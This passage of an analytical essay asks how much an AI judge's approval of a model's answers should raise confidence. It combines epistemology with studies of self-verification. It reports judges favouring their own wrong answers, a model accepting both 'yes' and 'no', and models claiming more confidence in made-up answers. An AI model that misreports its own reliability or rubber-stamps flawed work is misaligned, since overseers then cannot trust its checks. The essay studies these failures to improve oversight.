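Their solution is to label tools by what they do. Observers, such as sensors and database queries, report the state of the world. Computations, such as sorting and filtering, transform existing observations by fixed rules. Generators, which include judges as well as the models that write answers, produce new claims. Only observers and computations may supply observations.

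The proof has a gap because its last step requires the comment to come from "the same epistemic process" as the original claim, but its assumptions establish only that the two outputs are of the same type. Two doctors' opinions are also of the same type, and that doesn't make the second circular support for the first. The support would be circular if the second doctor had simply repeated the first opinion, and weak if both doctors had learned the same mistake. Whether either is true depends on the particular doctors or models.

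The more general claim, that a verdict adds no warrant, follows from Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of warrant. Suppose tests against known answers show that a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Its "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that an answer is right from 50% to 90%. By their definition, the answer still gains no warrant, because a language model produced the verdict. A lack of warrant in this sense is therefore no reason to ignore the verdict.

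Sensors make random errors too, but we treat a thermometer's reading as an observation because people have compared thermometers with known temperatures. A judge's test results seem to provide the same kind of support, yet Romanchuk and Bondar say that calibrating the judge can't solve the problem. They could reply that a thermometer works the same way every time, while a judge that did well on past questions may fail on a new type. That is a good reason to doubt a particular judge, but more testing can reduce that doubt, whereas testing couldn't change a conclusion that follows from a definition.

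The labels have a similar problem. Romanchuk and Bondar say that warrant should depend on a claim's content, not the channel it came through, but their sample code marks every claim from a generator as weak. A valid proof written by a model would get the same label as a guess, even though mathematical derivation is one of their examples of a validated rule.

They are right that a system should record where its claims came from. When the software in their example files the diagnosis as an observation, it loses the model's confidence score, which was only 0.65. Someone who later investigates a bad decision will find only that an expert tool recommended it.

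*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (Mason and Anand, 2026) makes a narrower argument about what a judge can see. Suppose a user asks what Dr. Yamamoto's 2021 study concluded about mitochondrial decay, and a model writes a fluent summary. If the summary would read the same whether the study exists or the model made it up, judges that see only the text can't tell which is true, no matter how many there are, but a judge that searches for the study can.

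This argument needs no special definition of warrant, but it applies fully only when the texts would be the same. In Mason and Anand's own tests, made-up answers tended to be longer than factual ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, length alone scored 0.63 at telling them apart, and combinations of clues from the text scored at most 0.70. A measure that does not appear in the text, the model's uncertainty at each word, scored 0.757.

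### Could a wrong answer have failed?

Mayo's idea of a severe test is less absolute, because it depends on whether a wrong answer would very probably have failed the check, rather than on whether the check reuses data. Using new data doesn't guarantee a severe test. The medical self-checks were poor tests by this standard because they accepted most wrong answers. A self-check that accepted only 10% of wrong answers would be much better, even though it would reuse the image and the model in the same way.

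A judge that accepted one answer in a hundred at random would accept few wrong answers, so a low false acceptance rate isn't enough to make a judge's acceptance good evidence that an answer is right. The random judge fails Mayo's condition that the data must fit the hypothesis, because it is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one.

Mayo also points out that a test can be severe for one part of a claim and not for the rest. Good measurements of starlight bending around the Sun could severely test what general relativity predicts about that effect, but not the whole theory, which might have been wrong in ways the measurements did not test. Similarly, a judge may be good at catching arithmetic errors but miss that the generator has misread the question. Its approval is good evidence that the arithmetic is right, but the answer could still easily be wrong.

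This approach is more useful than a ban on reuse, but someone has to decide which wrong answers to test the judge on. If researchers insert obvious errors into good answers, a judge may catch nearly all of them and still accept the mistakes the generator actually makes. So the false acceptance rate has to be measured on the generator's own errors.

The number of attempts matters too. Mayo describes a researcher who tries to show that a quantity is not zero by collecting data until the margin of error excludes zero. If the researcher continues long enough, they can get this result even if the true value is zero. Similarly, a pipeline that rewrites an answer until the judge accepts it may have a much higher false acceptance rate than the rate for single answers.

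### When the reader can inspect the argument

A reader who can directly inspect the grounds for a claim, as with a mathematical proof, doesn't need to know how reliable the judge is or who wrote the claim. Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, calls this verification and distinguishes it from testimony, where people can't inspect the grounds and so have to consider whether the source has relevant expertise or a reason to mislead them. Loi thinks most of what AI systems deal with is testimony.

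If a judge model reports that line 12 of a proof divides by zero, a reader can check line 12. It doesn't matter that the same model wrote the proof, because the reader is no longer relying on the model's word. An argument that readers can check this way doesn't need to come from an independent source.

But someone has to do the inspecting. A mathematician who works through a proof has verified it, while a reader who sees only the judge's "yes" has testimony that it is sound. A rejection is often easier to verify than an acceptance, because the judge can point to a particular error. If the judge reports no errors, the reader still has to check the whole proof. And if a model places a finding on the left side of an image, a written explanation doesn't help much unless the reader can also interpret the image.

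A model acting as judge may also respond to things other than the argument itself. Loi reports an experiment in which models rated the strength of short political arguments attributed to different organisations. GPT-6 Sol gave an argument based on national security an average of 0.36 out of 1 when the prompt attributed it to CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when the same text was attributed to the College Republicans. An argument based on civil rights got almost the same rating from both sources, 0.74 and 0.72, so the model did not simply give lower ratings to everything from CODEPINK. Other models, including GPT-4o, showed only small effects.

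Loi objects to lowering the score for an argument's strength because of doubts about whether an organisation would really make it, but not to considering the source of testimony. If such doubts can lower the score even when the whole argument is in the prompt, a judge's verdict doesn't always come from inspecting the argument.

### A judge that certifies itself

Readers who can't inspect the argument themselves need to know the judge's error rates. One option might be to have the judge help measure them. Philosophers have studied a similar idea through an example that Jonathan Vogel published in 2000, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes. Roxanne's car has a reliable petrol gauge, but she has no evidence that it is reliable. One day the gauge reads "full", so she believes the tank is full and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. She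 does the same on many other days, never checking the tank, and concludes from this perfect record that the gauge is reliable.

Vogel called this bootstrapping and used it against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight and her gauge are both reliable, so the theory implies that each of her beliefs is justified, including her conclusion that the gauge is reliable. Stewart Cohen argued that other theories have the same problem if they allow a source to give us knowledge before we know that it is reliable. We could then use that knowledge to learn that the source is reliable, which seems too easy.

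A developer would make Roxanne's mistake by scoring a judge against an answer key made from the judge's own verdicts, which would give the judge a perfect score however bad it was.

Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* explains what is wrong with this by defining a "no-lose investigation". In such an investigation, someone starts without justification for a claim. She knows in advance that the investigation won't give her justification to reject the claim, and that if the claim is true, she will end up justified in believing it. Titelbaum argues that a correct theory of justification should rule out such investigations, apart from a few special cases such as memory loss.

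He illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his real conquests if the rumour is true and to invent convincing ones if it isn't. The jester obeys, and his stories all happen to be true. But the king would have heard such stories whether or not the rumour was true, so they give him no reason to believe it.

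A self-check can sometimes reveal errors, because a judge that starts from a fresh context can disagree with the generator or with its own earlier verdict. Suppose a developer runs a judge twice on 100 answers and it contradicts itself on ten of them. At least ten of the 200 verdicts must be wrong, so the developer knows without any outside help that the judge's error rate on this test is at least 5%.

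If the judge never contradicts itself, though, the developer learns much less. Alvin Goldman suggested that we would notice if our eyesight were randomly unreliable, because we would form many inconsistent beliefs. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that we might not notice if it were systematically unreliable. Similarly, a judge that always mistakes a dark stain for cancer may never contradict itself.

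Asking the judge whether it is reliable is even less useful. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this kind of check to asking a man whether he is honest. The man's reply is uninformative because he would give the same one either way, but a model's report about itself can be misleading. When Mason and Anand asked models from four families how confident they were in their answers, the models tended to report more confidence in made-up answers than in correct ones.

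Refusing to rely on any source until another has shown it to be reliable would avoid bootstrapping, but the second source would then need a third, and eventually we would run out of sources. William Alston argued that we can't even show that our senses are reliable without relying on them at some point. Titelbaum's proposal also has a drawback, since the theories he finds that rule out no-lose investigations all give up something many philosophers want to keep.

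Developers are in an easier position, because they already trust some sources other than the judge. Roxanne could put a dipstick in the tank, and a developer can compare the judge's verdicts with known answers or expert opinions. Experts make mistakes too, but they can reject an answer that the judge accepted, just as a dipstick can come out dry when the gauge reads "full".

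## How much should a related model's approval raise confidence?

Once a developer has compared a judge's verdicts with known answers, she can calculate how much an approval should raise her confidence. An approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the share of right answers the judge approves, divided by the share of wrong answers it approves. But a judge may be good at spotting one model's mistakes and bad at spotting another's, so she has to decide which model's answers to use when measuring those rates.

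Suppose she picks one of the generator's answers at random. The probability that the answer is right and the judge accepts it is the share of the generator's answers that are right, multiplied by the share of those that the judge accepts. The probability that the answer is wrong and the judge accepts it anyway is the share that are wrong, multiplied by the share of those that the judge accepts. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is right. With a vertical bar for "given that", this is:

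P(right | accept) / P(wrong | accept) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(accept | right, this generator) / P(accept | wrong, this generator)]

Every term describes one generator's answers. The prior odds come from that generator's record, so they already include any support an answer gets from having come from that generator. The judge's approval adds support only if the judge is more likely to accept this generator's right answers than its wrong ones.

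### Three judges and one generator

Suppose a hypothetical generator answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. Three judges check its answers, and each accepts 630 of the 700 right ones, or 90%. They differ only on the 300 wrong answers. A judge unrelated to the generator accepts 20% of them, and a related judge accepts 60%. The third judge shares all of the generator's errors, so it can't tell wrong answers from right ones and accepts 90% of the wrong ones too.

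| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Likelihood ratio of an approval | Confidence after approval | Confidence after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 60 of 300 | 4.5 | 91% | 23% |
| Related | 180 of 300 | 1.5 | 78% | 37% |
| Shares every error | 270 of 300 | 1 | 70% | 70% |

The related judge accepts 810 answers, of which 630 are right, so its approval raises confidence from 70% to 78%. Approval from the third judge leaves confidence at 70%.

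The developer will be too confident in the answers the related judge approves if she tests it on other models' mistakes. If it accepts only 20% of those mistakes, for example, she will believe that an approved answer has a 91% chance of being right, when the true figure is 78%. Jin and colleagues found a difference in this direction among the medical models.

She might notice a problem when the judge accepts 810 answers instead of the 690 she expected. But if she doesn't know how often the generator is right, she could explain the extra approvals by assuming it is right 87% of the time. The judge's leniency would then make the generator look better than it is.

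A related judge can do this much damage without sharing every error. Suppose it accepts 90% of the wrong answers that come from mistakes it shares with the generator, and 20% of the rest, the same rate as the unrelated judge. It would accept 60% of all the wrong answers if it shared about 57% of the generator's mistakes.

Even rates measured on the right generator can mislead if they average over very different questions. Suppose half of the 1,000 questions are easy, and the generator answers 450 of the easy ones and 250 of the hard ones correctly. The related judge still accepts 90% of the right answers to both kinds of question. It accepts 10 of the 50 wrong answers to easy questions and 170 of the 250 wrong answers to hard ones, which makes 180 as before. An approved answer then has a 98% chance of being right if the question is easy and a 57% chance if it is hard. The average of 78% is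 about 20 points too low for easy questions and about 20 points too high for hard ones. On the hard questions, where the developer most wants help, the judge's approval raises her confidence only from 50% to 57%.

### Why a rejection can be worth more

The related judge rejects 70 right answers and 120 wrong ones, so a rejected answer has a 37% chance of being right. A rejection therefore lowers confidence by 33 points, while an approval raises it by only 8. A model's criticism of its own answer can be informative even when its approval is weak evidence.

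Before the developer sees the verdict, her confidence is 70%, so her average confidence afterwards, weighted by how often each verdict occurs, must also be 70%. The judge approves 81% of answers, so an approval can't raise her confidence much, while a rejection is rarer and lowers it more.

The same reasoning limits how much any lenient judge's approval can raise confidence. If a generator produces only 700 right answers and the judge accepts 810, at least 110 of the accepted answers are wrong. Even if the judge accepts every right answer, the chance that an accepted answer is right is at most 700 in 810, or 86%. A developer who knows her generator's accuracy can calculate this limit by counting approvals, without checking which ones were mistaken.

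Rejections are more informative here because the judge is lenient, not because it is related to the generator. Suppose the developer tells the judge to be much stricter, and it then accepts 40% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. An approval now raises confidence to 82%, and a rejection lowers it only to 64%, because the judge rejects 420 right answers along with 240 wrong ones. If she tells a judge to find a flaw in every answer and it does, its criticisms are as uninformative as approvals from a judge that accepts everything.

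### Asking the same judge again

Suppose the related judge accepts an answer, and the developer runs the judge again in a fresh context and it accepts again. If she treats the second acceptance as new evidence with the same ratio of 1.5, she will multiply the prior odds by 1.5 twice and arrive at a probability of 84%.

But the second ratio must account for the first approval. The answers the judge has already accepted are an unrepresentative sample, because they include the wrong answers it is worst at detecting. If it again accepts 98% of the right answers in this group and 95% of the wrong ones, the second approval has a ratio of 98 to 95, or about 1.03, and confidence rises from 77.8% to 78.3%. In the example, about 617 right answers and 171 wrong ones pass both checks, so the second check removes only nine more wrong answers.

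A second verdict is more informative if it is a rejection. On a second run, the judge rejects 2% of the right answers it had accepted and 5% of the wrong ones, a ratio of 0.4, so confidence drops to 58%. But it rejects fewer than 3% of the accepted answers overall, so running it again would rarely change the developer's mind, though a rejection would be worth taking seriously.

### When agreement adds nothing

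In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) uses the same kind of calculation to study how a layperson should respond when several experts agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If the guru accepts a claim, each follower is certain to accept it too, whether it is true or false. The ratio for a follower's agreement is therefore 1, so the followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own belief, however many there are. Each follower is as reliable as the guru because they hold the same beliefs, so knowing that each person in a group is reliable isn't enough to show that their agreement adds evidence.

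Goldman considers followers who agree with the guru only 80% or 40% of the time. Their agreement still adds nothing if they are just as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when the guru is right. Goldman calls such a follower a "non-discriminating reflector". The judge that shares every error is one, because it accepts 90% of the generator's right answers and 90% of its wrong ones.

The second person's agreement adds evidence only if they are more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Goldman describes two ways this can happen. The second person may reach the conclusion separately, as when two people see the same event or run different experiments. Or they may listen to the first person's reasons, look for objections the first never considered, and agree only after answering them. A judge can likewise solve the problem itself and compare answers, or read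 the generator's reasoning and look for flaws.

Dellsén, in *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, recommends something like the first method for human experts. For example, a doctor giving a second opinion might set aside the first diagnosis and report what the symptoms and test results suggest to her. She may privately give the first diagnosis some weight, but her report is more useful to the patient if she leaves that out. Dellsén argues that, other things being equal, agreement among experts who work this way is a better guide to the truth. A developer can similarly hide the generator's answer until the judge has produced its own. This prevents the judge from copying the answer but won't help if both models learned the same mistake in training.

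Goldman argued that independence is a poor starting assumption about experts, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third person, even if they have never influenced each other. He was replying to the philosopher John Pollock, who had suggested justifying the counting of experts by assuming that sources are independent until there is evidence that they aren't. Goldman's argument seems at least as strong for language models, many of which learned from overlapping text.

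In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett gives an example in which nobody copies anyone. Dawn judges a chicken's sex by how it moves its head, and millions of other people judge it by how it struts. Each method is right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. A chicken walks past, and Dawn judges it to be female while everyone else judges it to be male. An onlooker should think male and female equally likely, because only two methods have been used and they disagree. Once the onlooker knows what one of the millions thinks, she can predict with certainty what the rest think. Barnett concludes that opinions should count as one if someone could have predicted them with certainty from one another. By the same reasoning, a million copies of a model that always give the same verdict as one another would count as one opinion.

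### When a dependent opinion still counts

Goldman also stated his conclusion as a general principle: if two opinions depend totally on each other, only one should count. Alves and Posselt point out in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that scientists constantly rely on each other's results, so if dependence removed all the weight from an opinion, a consensus among scientists might be worth little. They also review criticisms of the principle. David Coady objected in 2006 that it is not true in general. He argued that Goldman's proof relies on an assumption Goldman is not entitled to make, and that Goldman's examples, such as the spread of rumours, are unconvincing.

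A second opinion can still add evidence when it depends only partly on the same source as the first. Alves and Posselt describe two experts who separately read the same new book and come to believe one of its claims. Both rely on the book, but each also uses her own expertise to assess the claim, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one. Two models that learned a claim from the same textbook could be partly independent in a similar way if one of them could also test it.

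Someone who copies an answer can still add support for it. Barnett describes an argument by Jennifer Lackey about a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad first considered whether Beth was good at the subject, his choice to copy her is evidence that she is.

Suppose the question has two possible answers, and an outsider thinks Beth is equally likely to be a strong student, who would be right 90% of the time, or a guesser, who would be right 50% of the time. Beth's answer then has a 70% chance of being right. Suppose also that Chad, without looking at the question, would copy a strong student 80% of the time and a guesser 40% of the time. When the outsider learns that Chad copied Beth, the chance that Beth is a strong student rises from one-half to two-thirds, and the chance that her answer is right rises to 77%.

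This example is consistent with Goldman's calculation. Chad is more likely to agree with Beth when she is right, because she is more likely to be right when she is a strong student. But the example also shows that a copied opinion isn't necessarily worthless. Chad's choice would add nothing if the outsider already knew exactly how good Beth was.

The developer is usually closer to that last position. She has tested the generator and knows it is right 70% of the time. If a judge accepts an answer only because it comes from a generally good model, the judge is using information she has already counted. A judge that could identify which kinds of questions the generator answers well would still help her, even if it couldn't answer them itself.

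### Can one source be better than two?

So far, a second approval from the same judge has been worth less than an approval from a separate judge. Most scientists would expect this. It is an instance of what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis, the idea that varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly than uniform evidence, other things being equal. But Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, found conditions under which the thesis is false.

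They assume that an instrument is either perfectly reliable or gives random results, and that nobody knows which. Suppose an instrument has a 20% chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one returns "yes" 20% of the time, whether or not the claim is true. We use it to check 1,000 claims, half of them true, and its chance of being reliable is independent for each claim.

Of the 500 true claims, the source is reliable on 100 and approves them all. It answers at random on the other 400 and approves 80. Of the 500 false claims, it rejects all those on which it is reliable and approves 80 of the rest at random. So it approves 260 claims, of which 180 are true, and one approval raises confidence from 50% to 69%.

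Now we ask the same source again about those 260 claims. In the 100 cases where it is reliable, it answers "yes" again. In the other 160, it again answers at random, with "yes" for 16 true claims and 16 false ones. Of the 132 claims approved twice, 116 (88%) are true. If the second approval had come from a separate source with the same properties, confidence would have risen to only 84%.

Repeated approvals from one source are better evidence here than approvals from two separate sources, because they also show that the source is probably reliable. The chance that it is reliable is 38% after one approval and 76% after two, since a source that answered at random would probably have answered "no" at least once. A separate second source would probably be unreliable, and the first source's approval would not change that.

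In a simplified version of the model that François Claveau later used, one source is better than two when

(1 − r) × (1 − a) > ½

where r is the chance that a source is reliable and a is the chance that an unreliable one answers "yes". In the example, this product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. It can exceed one-half only if the source is probably unreliable and an unreliable source usually answers "no".

### Random errors and fixed ones

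Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objects that real sources seldom fail at random. He imagines an economist calculating the correlation between unemployment and the length of unemployment benefits on a computer. The correlation may be poor evidence that longer benefits cause unemployment, because something else may cause both, but she will get the same number if she runs the command again. Under Bovens and Hartmann's model, this repeated result should reassure her, because an unreliable result could have changed.

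Claveau also discusses OPERA, an experiment that in 2011 appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. Physicists suspected a systematic fault in the equipment. Claveau thinks they would have been unimpressed if the team had repeated the experiment with exactly the same setup and got the same result, since the same fault could have produced it again. The cause later turned out to be a defect in the detector. A second group, ICARUS, could help because it used a different detector, although its neutrinos came from the same beam.

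So Claveau changed one assumption. In his model, an unreliable source is biased and always gives the same answer, either "yes" or "no". We may not know which way it is biased, but after one "yes" we know that it will answer "yes" again, so a second report from the same source adds nothing. The table applies both models to the example above.

| Evidence | Unreliable sources answer at random | Unreliable sources always give the same answer |
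|---|---|---|
| One approval | 69% | 69% |
| Two approvals from one source | 88% | 69% |
| Two approvals from separate sources | 84% | 84% |

With this change, two fully independent sources are always better than one source used twice. But Claveau also considered sources that share only some of their reasons for being unreliable. He found that making them slightly more independent could weaken the evidence, though only if each source had less than about an 18% chance of being reliable.

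Landes (2020), in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence*, found a mistake in Claveau's measure of partial independence, which for some settings gives events a negative probability, such as −0.03%. Landes replaced it with a simpler measure that increases linearly from full dependence to full independence. With this measure, more independence always strengthens the evidence in Claveau's model. The exceptions that Bovens and Hartmann found remain, because they come from the assumption that unreliable sources answer at random.

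### Other exceptions

Evidence can also vary in what it tests. In *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau and Grenier kept the assumption that unreliable sources are biased, but let each source test a consequence of the hypothesis instead of the hypothesis itself. They confirmed that separate sources are better than one shared source, but found that testing a second consequence can be worse than testing the first one again.

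In one of their examples, a hypothesis starts with a probability of 50%, and the source has a 75% chance of being reliable. Each consequence has a 33% chance of occurring if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. When the source reports that the first consequence has occurred, the probability of the hypothesis rises to 79%. A second report on the same consequence leaves it at 79%. But if the source also reports that a different consequence has occurred, the probability falls to 67%. Both consequences were unlikely even if the hypothesis was true, so two positive reports suggest that the source always answers "yes". The probability that it always does so rises from 8% at the start to 67% after both reports.

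This should be less of a concern when a developer asks a judge separate questions about an answer, such as whether the arithmetic is correct and whether the units match, even though a judge that approves everything would pass the answer on every check. A right answer should pass all of them, whereas the hypothesis in the example usually fails to produce each consequence. According to Claveau and Grenier's formula, if a true hypothesis is certain to produce each consequence, testing a new consequence is always better than repeating an old test.

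They conclude that variety is a useful rule of thumb with many exceptions. Some of those exceptions depend on the measure of partial independence that Landes criticised, but the example with two consequences does not.

In *Formal Models of Inference for the Variety of Evidence Thesis*, Osimani and Landes drop the assumption that sources are either perfect or useless. Their reliable source sometimes makes random errors. Their biased source reports "yes" too often, like a drug trial paid for by the manufacturer, but its reports can still depend on the truth. In this model, repeating one source is better than using two only if a "yes" from a biased source has a higher likelihood ratio than a "yes" from a reliable one.

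A source that approves more often may still be better at telling true from false. Suppose a cautious judge accepts 50% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, while a lenient judge accepts 90% and 6%. The lenient judge accepts more wrong answers, but its approval is stronger evidence, because it is 15 times as likely to accept a right answer as a wrong one, compared with 10 times for the cautious judge. If we don't know which kind of judge we have, repeated approvals suggest that it is the lenient one, which should raise our confidence in the answers it approved. This would not hold if the lenient judge accepted 60% of wrong answers, as the related judge does.

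### Which kind of error do AI judges make?

Claveau's model seems closest for errors that come from training, though none of these models was designed for AI judges. A judge that associates dark staining with cancer will probably approve a mistaken diagnosis of a dark slide every time we ask. It may still be good at spotting other mistakes. So we have to classify the judge as reliable or biased separately for each question, and a good record on other questions can't show that it is reliable on this one.

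Language models' outputs are partly random, so some of their errors should disappear when we ask again. In the comparison Liu reports, a vote among sixteen samples from one model missed fewer invalid mathematical solutions than a single judgment did, so the model can't have made exactly the same errors every time.

Whether we treat a lenient judge's errors as fixed or random makes little difference to how much its second approval raises confidence. The related judge in the running example behaves as if it has a 30% chance of being able to tell whether an answer is right, and otherwise accepts six answers in seven, right or wrong. After one approval, confidence is 77.8%. A second approval would leave it at 77.8% if the judge's errors were fixed, and raise it to 78.7% if they were random. The earlier figure of 78.3% lies between the two. If the second approval came instead from a separate judge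 with the same acceptance rates and independent errors, confidence would rise to 84%. Bovens and Hartmann's exception can't apply to the related judge, because it requires a judge that rejects most answers when it can't tell whether they are right.

The difference matters much more for strict judges, such as one that rejects most proofs. A second approval from such a judge could be very good evidence, as in the example where confidence rose from 69% to 88%, or it could add nothing. To find out, a developer can collect wrong answers from her generator that the judge has accepted once, and run the judge on them again. If it rejects most of them the second time, its errors are largely random and repeated approvals are useful evidence. If it accepts nearly all of them again, she needs a different judge or a different kind of check.

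## Do models catch their own mistakes when asked to check them?

Researchers measure how often a model catches its own mistakes by asking it questions with known answers and then asking it to check what it wrote. In 2023, the Self-Refine and Reflexion papers reported better results when models criticised their own attempts and tried again. But according to *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026), Huang and colleagues then found that models often failed to correct reasoning errors without outside feedback, and sometimes did worse after trying. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) reports that a later survey by Kamoi and colleagues concluded that nobody had shown self-correction to work with feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it.

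Many of these experiments measured whether the final answer improved, which mixes detecting errors with correcting them. A model may detect an error but fail to correct it, or it may solve the problem again and correct an error it never detected. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 detected 82% of its errors and corrected 27%, while a Claude model detected 10% and corrected 29%. Only detection matters for whether a model's verdict on its answer is evidence, so experiments that score the verdict are more useful.

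### How much a check improves accuracy

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had 37 open models answer questions from nine benchmarks and judge their own and one another's answers. Their main measure, verifier gain, starts from a simple pipeline in which the generator keeps producing answers to a question until the judge accepts one. With enough attempts, the pipeline's accuracy should approach the judge's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. Verifier gain is the improvement over the generator alone:

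verifier gain = judge's precision − generator's accuracy

For the hypothetical generator that gets 700 of 1,000 questions right, the unrelated judge has a gain of 21 points, the related judge 8, and the judge that shares every error none. Each judge's gain is also how much its approval raises confidence in an answer. When Lu and colleagues ran the pipeline on 144 pairs of models, with up to ten attempts per question, the actual improvements followed the predicted ones.

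Models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more when another model from the same family checked them, and most when the checker came from a different family. Among pairs from different families, the gain shrank as the two models' solutions became more similar.

Models that answered questions more accurately tended to accept more of their own wrong answers when checking them, but slightly fewer wrong answers from other model families. Qwen3 and DeepSeek, the two strongest families, gained almost nothing from self-checks, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 gained a little.

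Lu and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already checked their answers while writing them. They searched the outputs for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found at least one in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the mistakes it can detect, another check by the same model will miss most of those that remain. The benefit of the first check is already included in the generator's accuracy, so a developer who raises her confidence again because of the second check could be counting the first one twice.

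This explanation fits the results, but a model can write "wait" without checking anything, and Lu and colleagues compared only four model families this way. A better test would stop the models from checking their work while they answer, then see whether a separate self-check became more useful.

Part of the pattern may come from how gains are measured. A generator that is right 95% of the time can gain at most 5 points. The unrelated judge, which adds 21 points when the generator is right 70% of the time, would add less than 4. A strong model has few errors to remove when it checks itself, while many of the generators it checks from other families are weaker and leave more. The strong model's few errors are also likely to be on the hardest questions, where any judge would struggle. So a small gain from self-checks doesn't prove that a model is especially bad at seeing its own mistakes.

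### Separating a model's own errors from hard questions

Jin and colleagues separated these explanations by having six medical models judge wrong answers from all six without knowing which model had written them. Because every model judged all 20,394 wrong answers, the researchers could tell whether a question was hard for all the judges, a judge was lenient, or a generator's errors were unusually plausible. They estimated these effects with a statistical model, then measured how much more readily each judge accepted its own wrong answers.

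A judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.32 and 8.53 times as high if it had written the answer itself. These are ratios of odds, so the acceptance rates differ by a smaller factor. For example, if a judge accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, it would accept 78% of comparable wrong answers of its own at the lower ratio and 93% at the higher.

The experiment doesn't show why this happens. A judge might favour its own answers, right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the judges favoured their own answers in both cases, but the preference was 7 points stronger for wrong ones. The difference ranged from 26 points for one model to −7 for another, so the pattern may not hold for every model.

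Another possibility is that the judge repeats the mistake. Jin and colleagues took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the models that wrote them to answer the questions again without seeing their earlier answers. The models got 125 right, about 8%, and in 76% of cases they gave the same wrong answer or one compatible with it. Most of these errors seem to be systematic rather than random, although some of the repetition may come from running models with randomness turned off.

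Some of the acceptances seem to reflect leniency. The model Phi-4 had accepted its own answers to 68 yes-or-no questions but gave the opposite answers when it solved them again. When Jin and colleagues asked it to judge those opposite answers, it accepted both "yes" and "no" for 63 of the 68.

The average false acceptance rate of 71.0% comes from small models working on an especially difficult kind of question. In a separate comparison of five models, false acceptance rates were 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models checked their own solutions much more accurately after training on that task.

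### Sending the verdict back to the generator

Jin and colleagues also had the generators revise their answers over five rounds. In each round, a judge with a fresh context assessed the current answer, and the generator received the verdict and the judge's explanation before answering again.

Depending on the dataset, between 66.9% and 96.0% of initially wrong answers ended up accepted but still wrong, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right. Across all the questions, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Asking the generator for "a corrected answer" may have contributed to this fall by leading it to abandon answers that were already right. With a redesigned check that looked for a decisive detail in the image, accuracy was 41.3%, so better verdicts kept the loop from lowering accuracy but barely raised it.

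### Knowing an answer and recognising it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. A model can check a completed Sudoku grid just by looking for repeated numbers in each row, column and box, but to check who discovered a chemical element, it needs the same knowledge it would need to answer the question. Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and two sets of mathematics problems than on questions that mainly tested knowledge. Multiplying two matrices is also a mathematical task, but the judges had to check the product by doing much the same calculation.

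Even with facts, recognising an answer can be easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. The models learned to recognise the right answers before they could produce them. The paper also found a similar gap in GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash when tested on old share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. When the models had probably seen a fact only a moderate number of times, they were better at telling the true figure from an altered one than at recalling it.

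Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves, so their finding is consistent with the poor results of self-checks. When a model produces a wrong answer, its training has made that answer seem likely, and the same training may make it look right to the judge. In another experiment, they taught the models a fact and then trained them on a new version of it. The models gave the new answer when asked the question, but when asked to check each answer, they often accepted both. An outdated answer could pass a self-check in the same way.

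*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) compares how often a model accepts its own wrong answers and wrong answers from elsewhere. The figures imply that the model accepted about 60% of its own wrong answers. It accepted 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the same topic and 2% of answers to a different question. Some of this difference may come from the questions, since a model's own errors are always on questions it got wrong, while someone can write a wrong answer to any question, including ones the model got right.

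Models can also be worse at fixing errors that appear to be their own. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports an experiment in which identical errors appeared either in a user's message or in the model's earlier output. Across 14 models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot", which measures how often a model failed to fix an error in its own output that it could fix in a user's message, was 64.5%. A fresh context may remove this problem by presenting the answer as someone else's, though the model judges in Jin and colleagues' study still favoured their own errors when they had fresh contexts and weren't told who wrote the answers.

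If a judge misses errors because it lacks the knowledge to avoid them, it should do worst on the errors it can't fix. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* by inserting errors into answers to 500 difficult requests. Gemini 3 Flash revised each faulty answer twice, once without help and once with feedback explaining how to fix it. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, did the same. Gemini then compared Qwen's two revisions in the cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the error. It chose the corrected revision 87.7% of the time when Gemini itself had fixed the error without feedback, and 72.2% of the time when it had needed the feedback.

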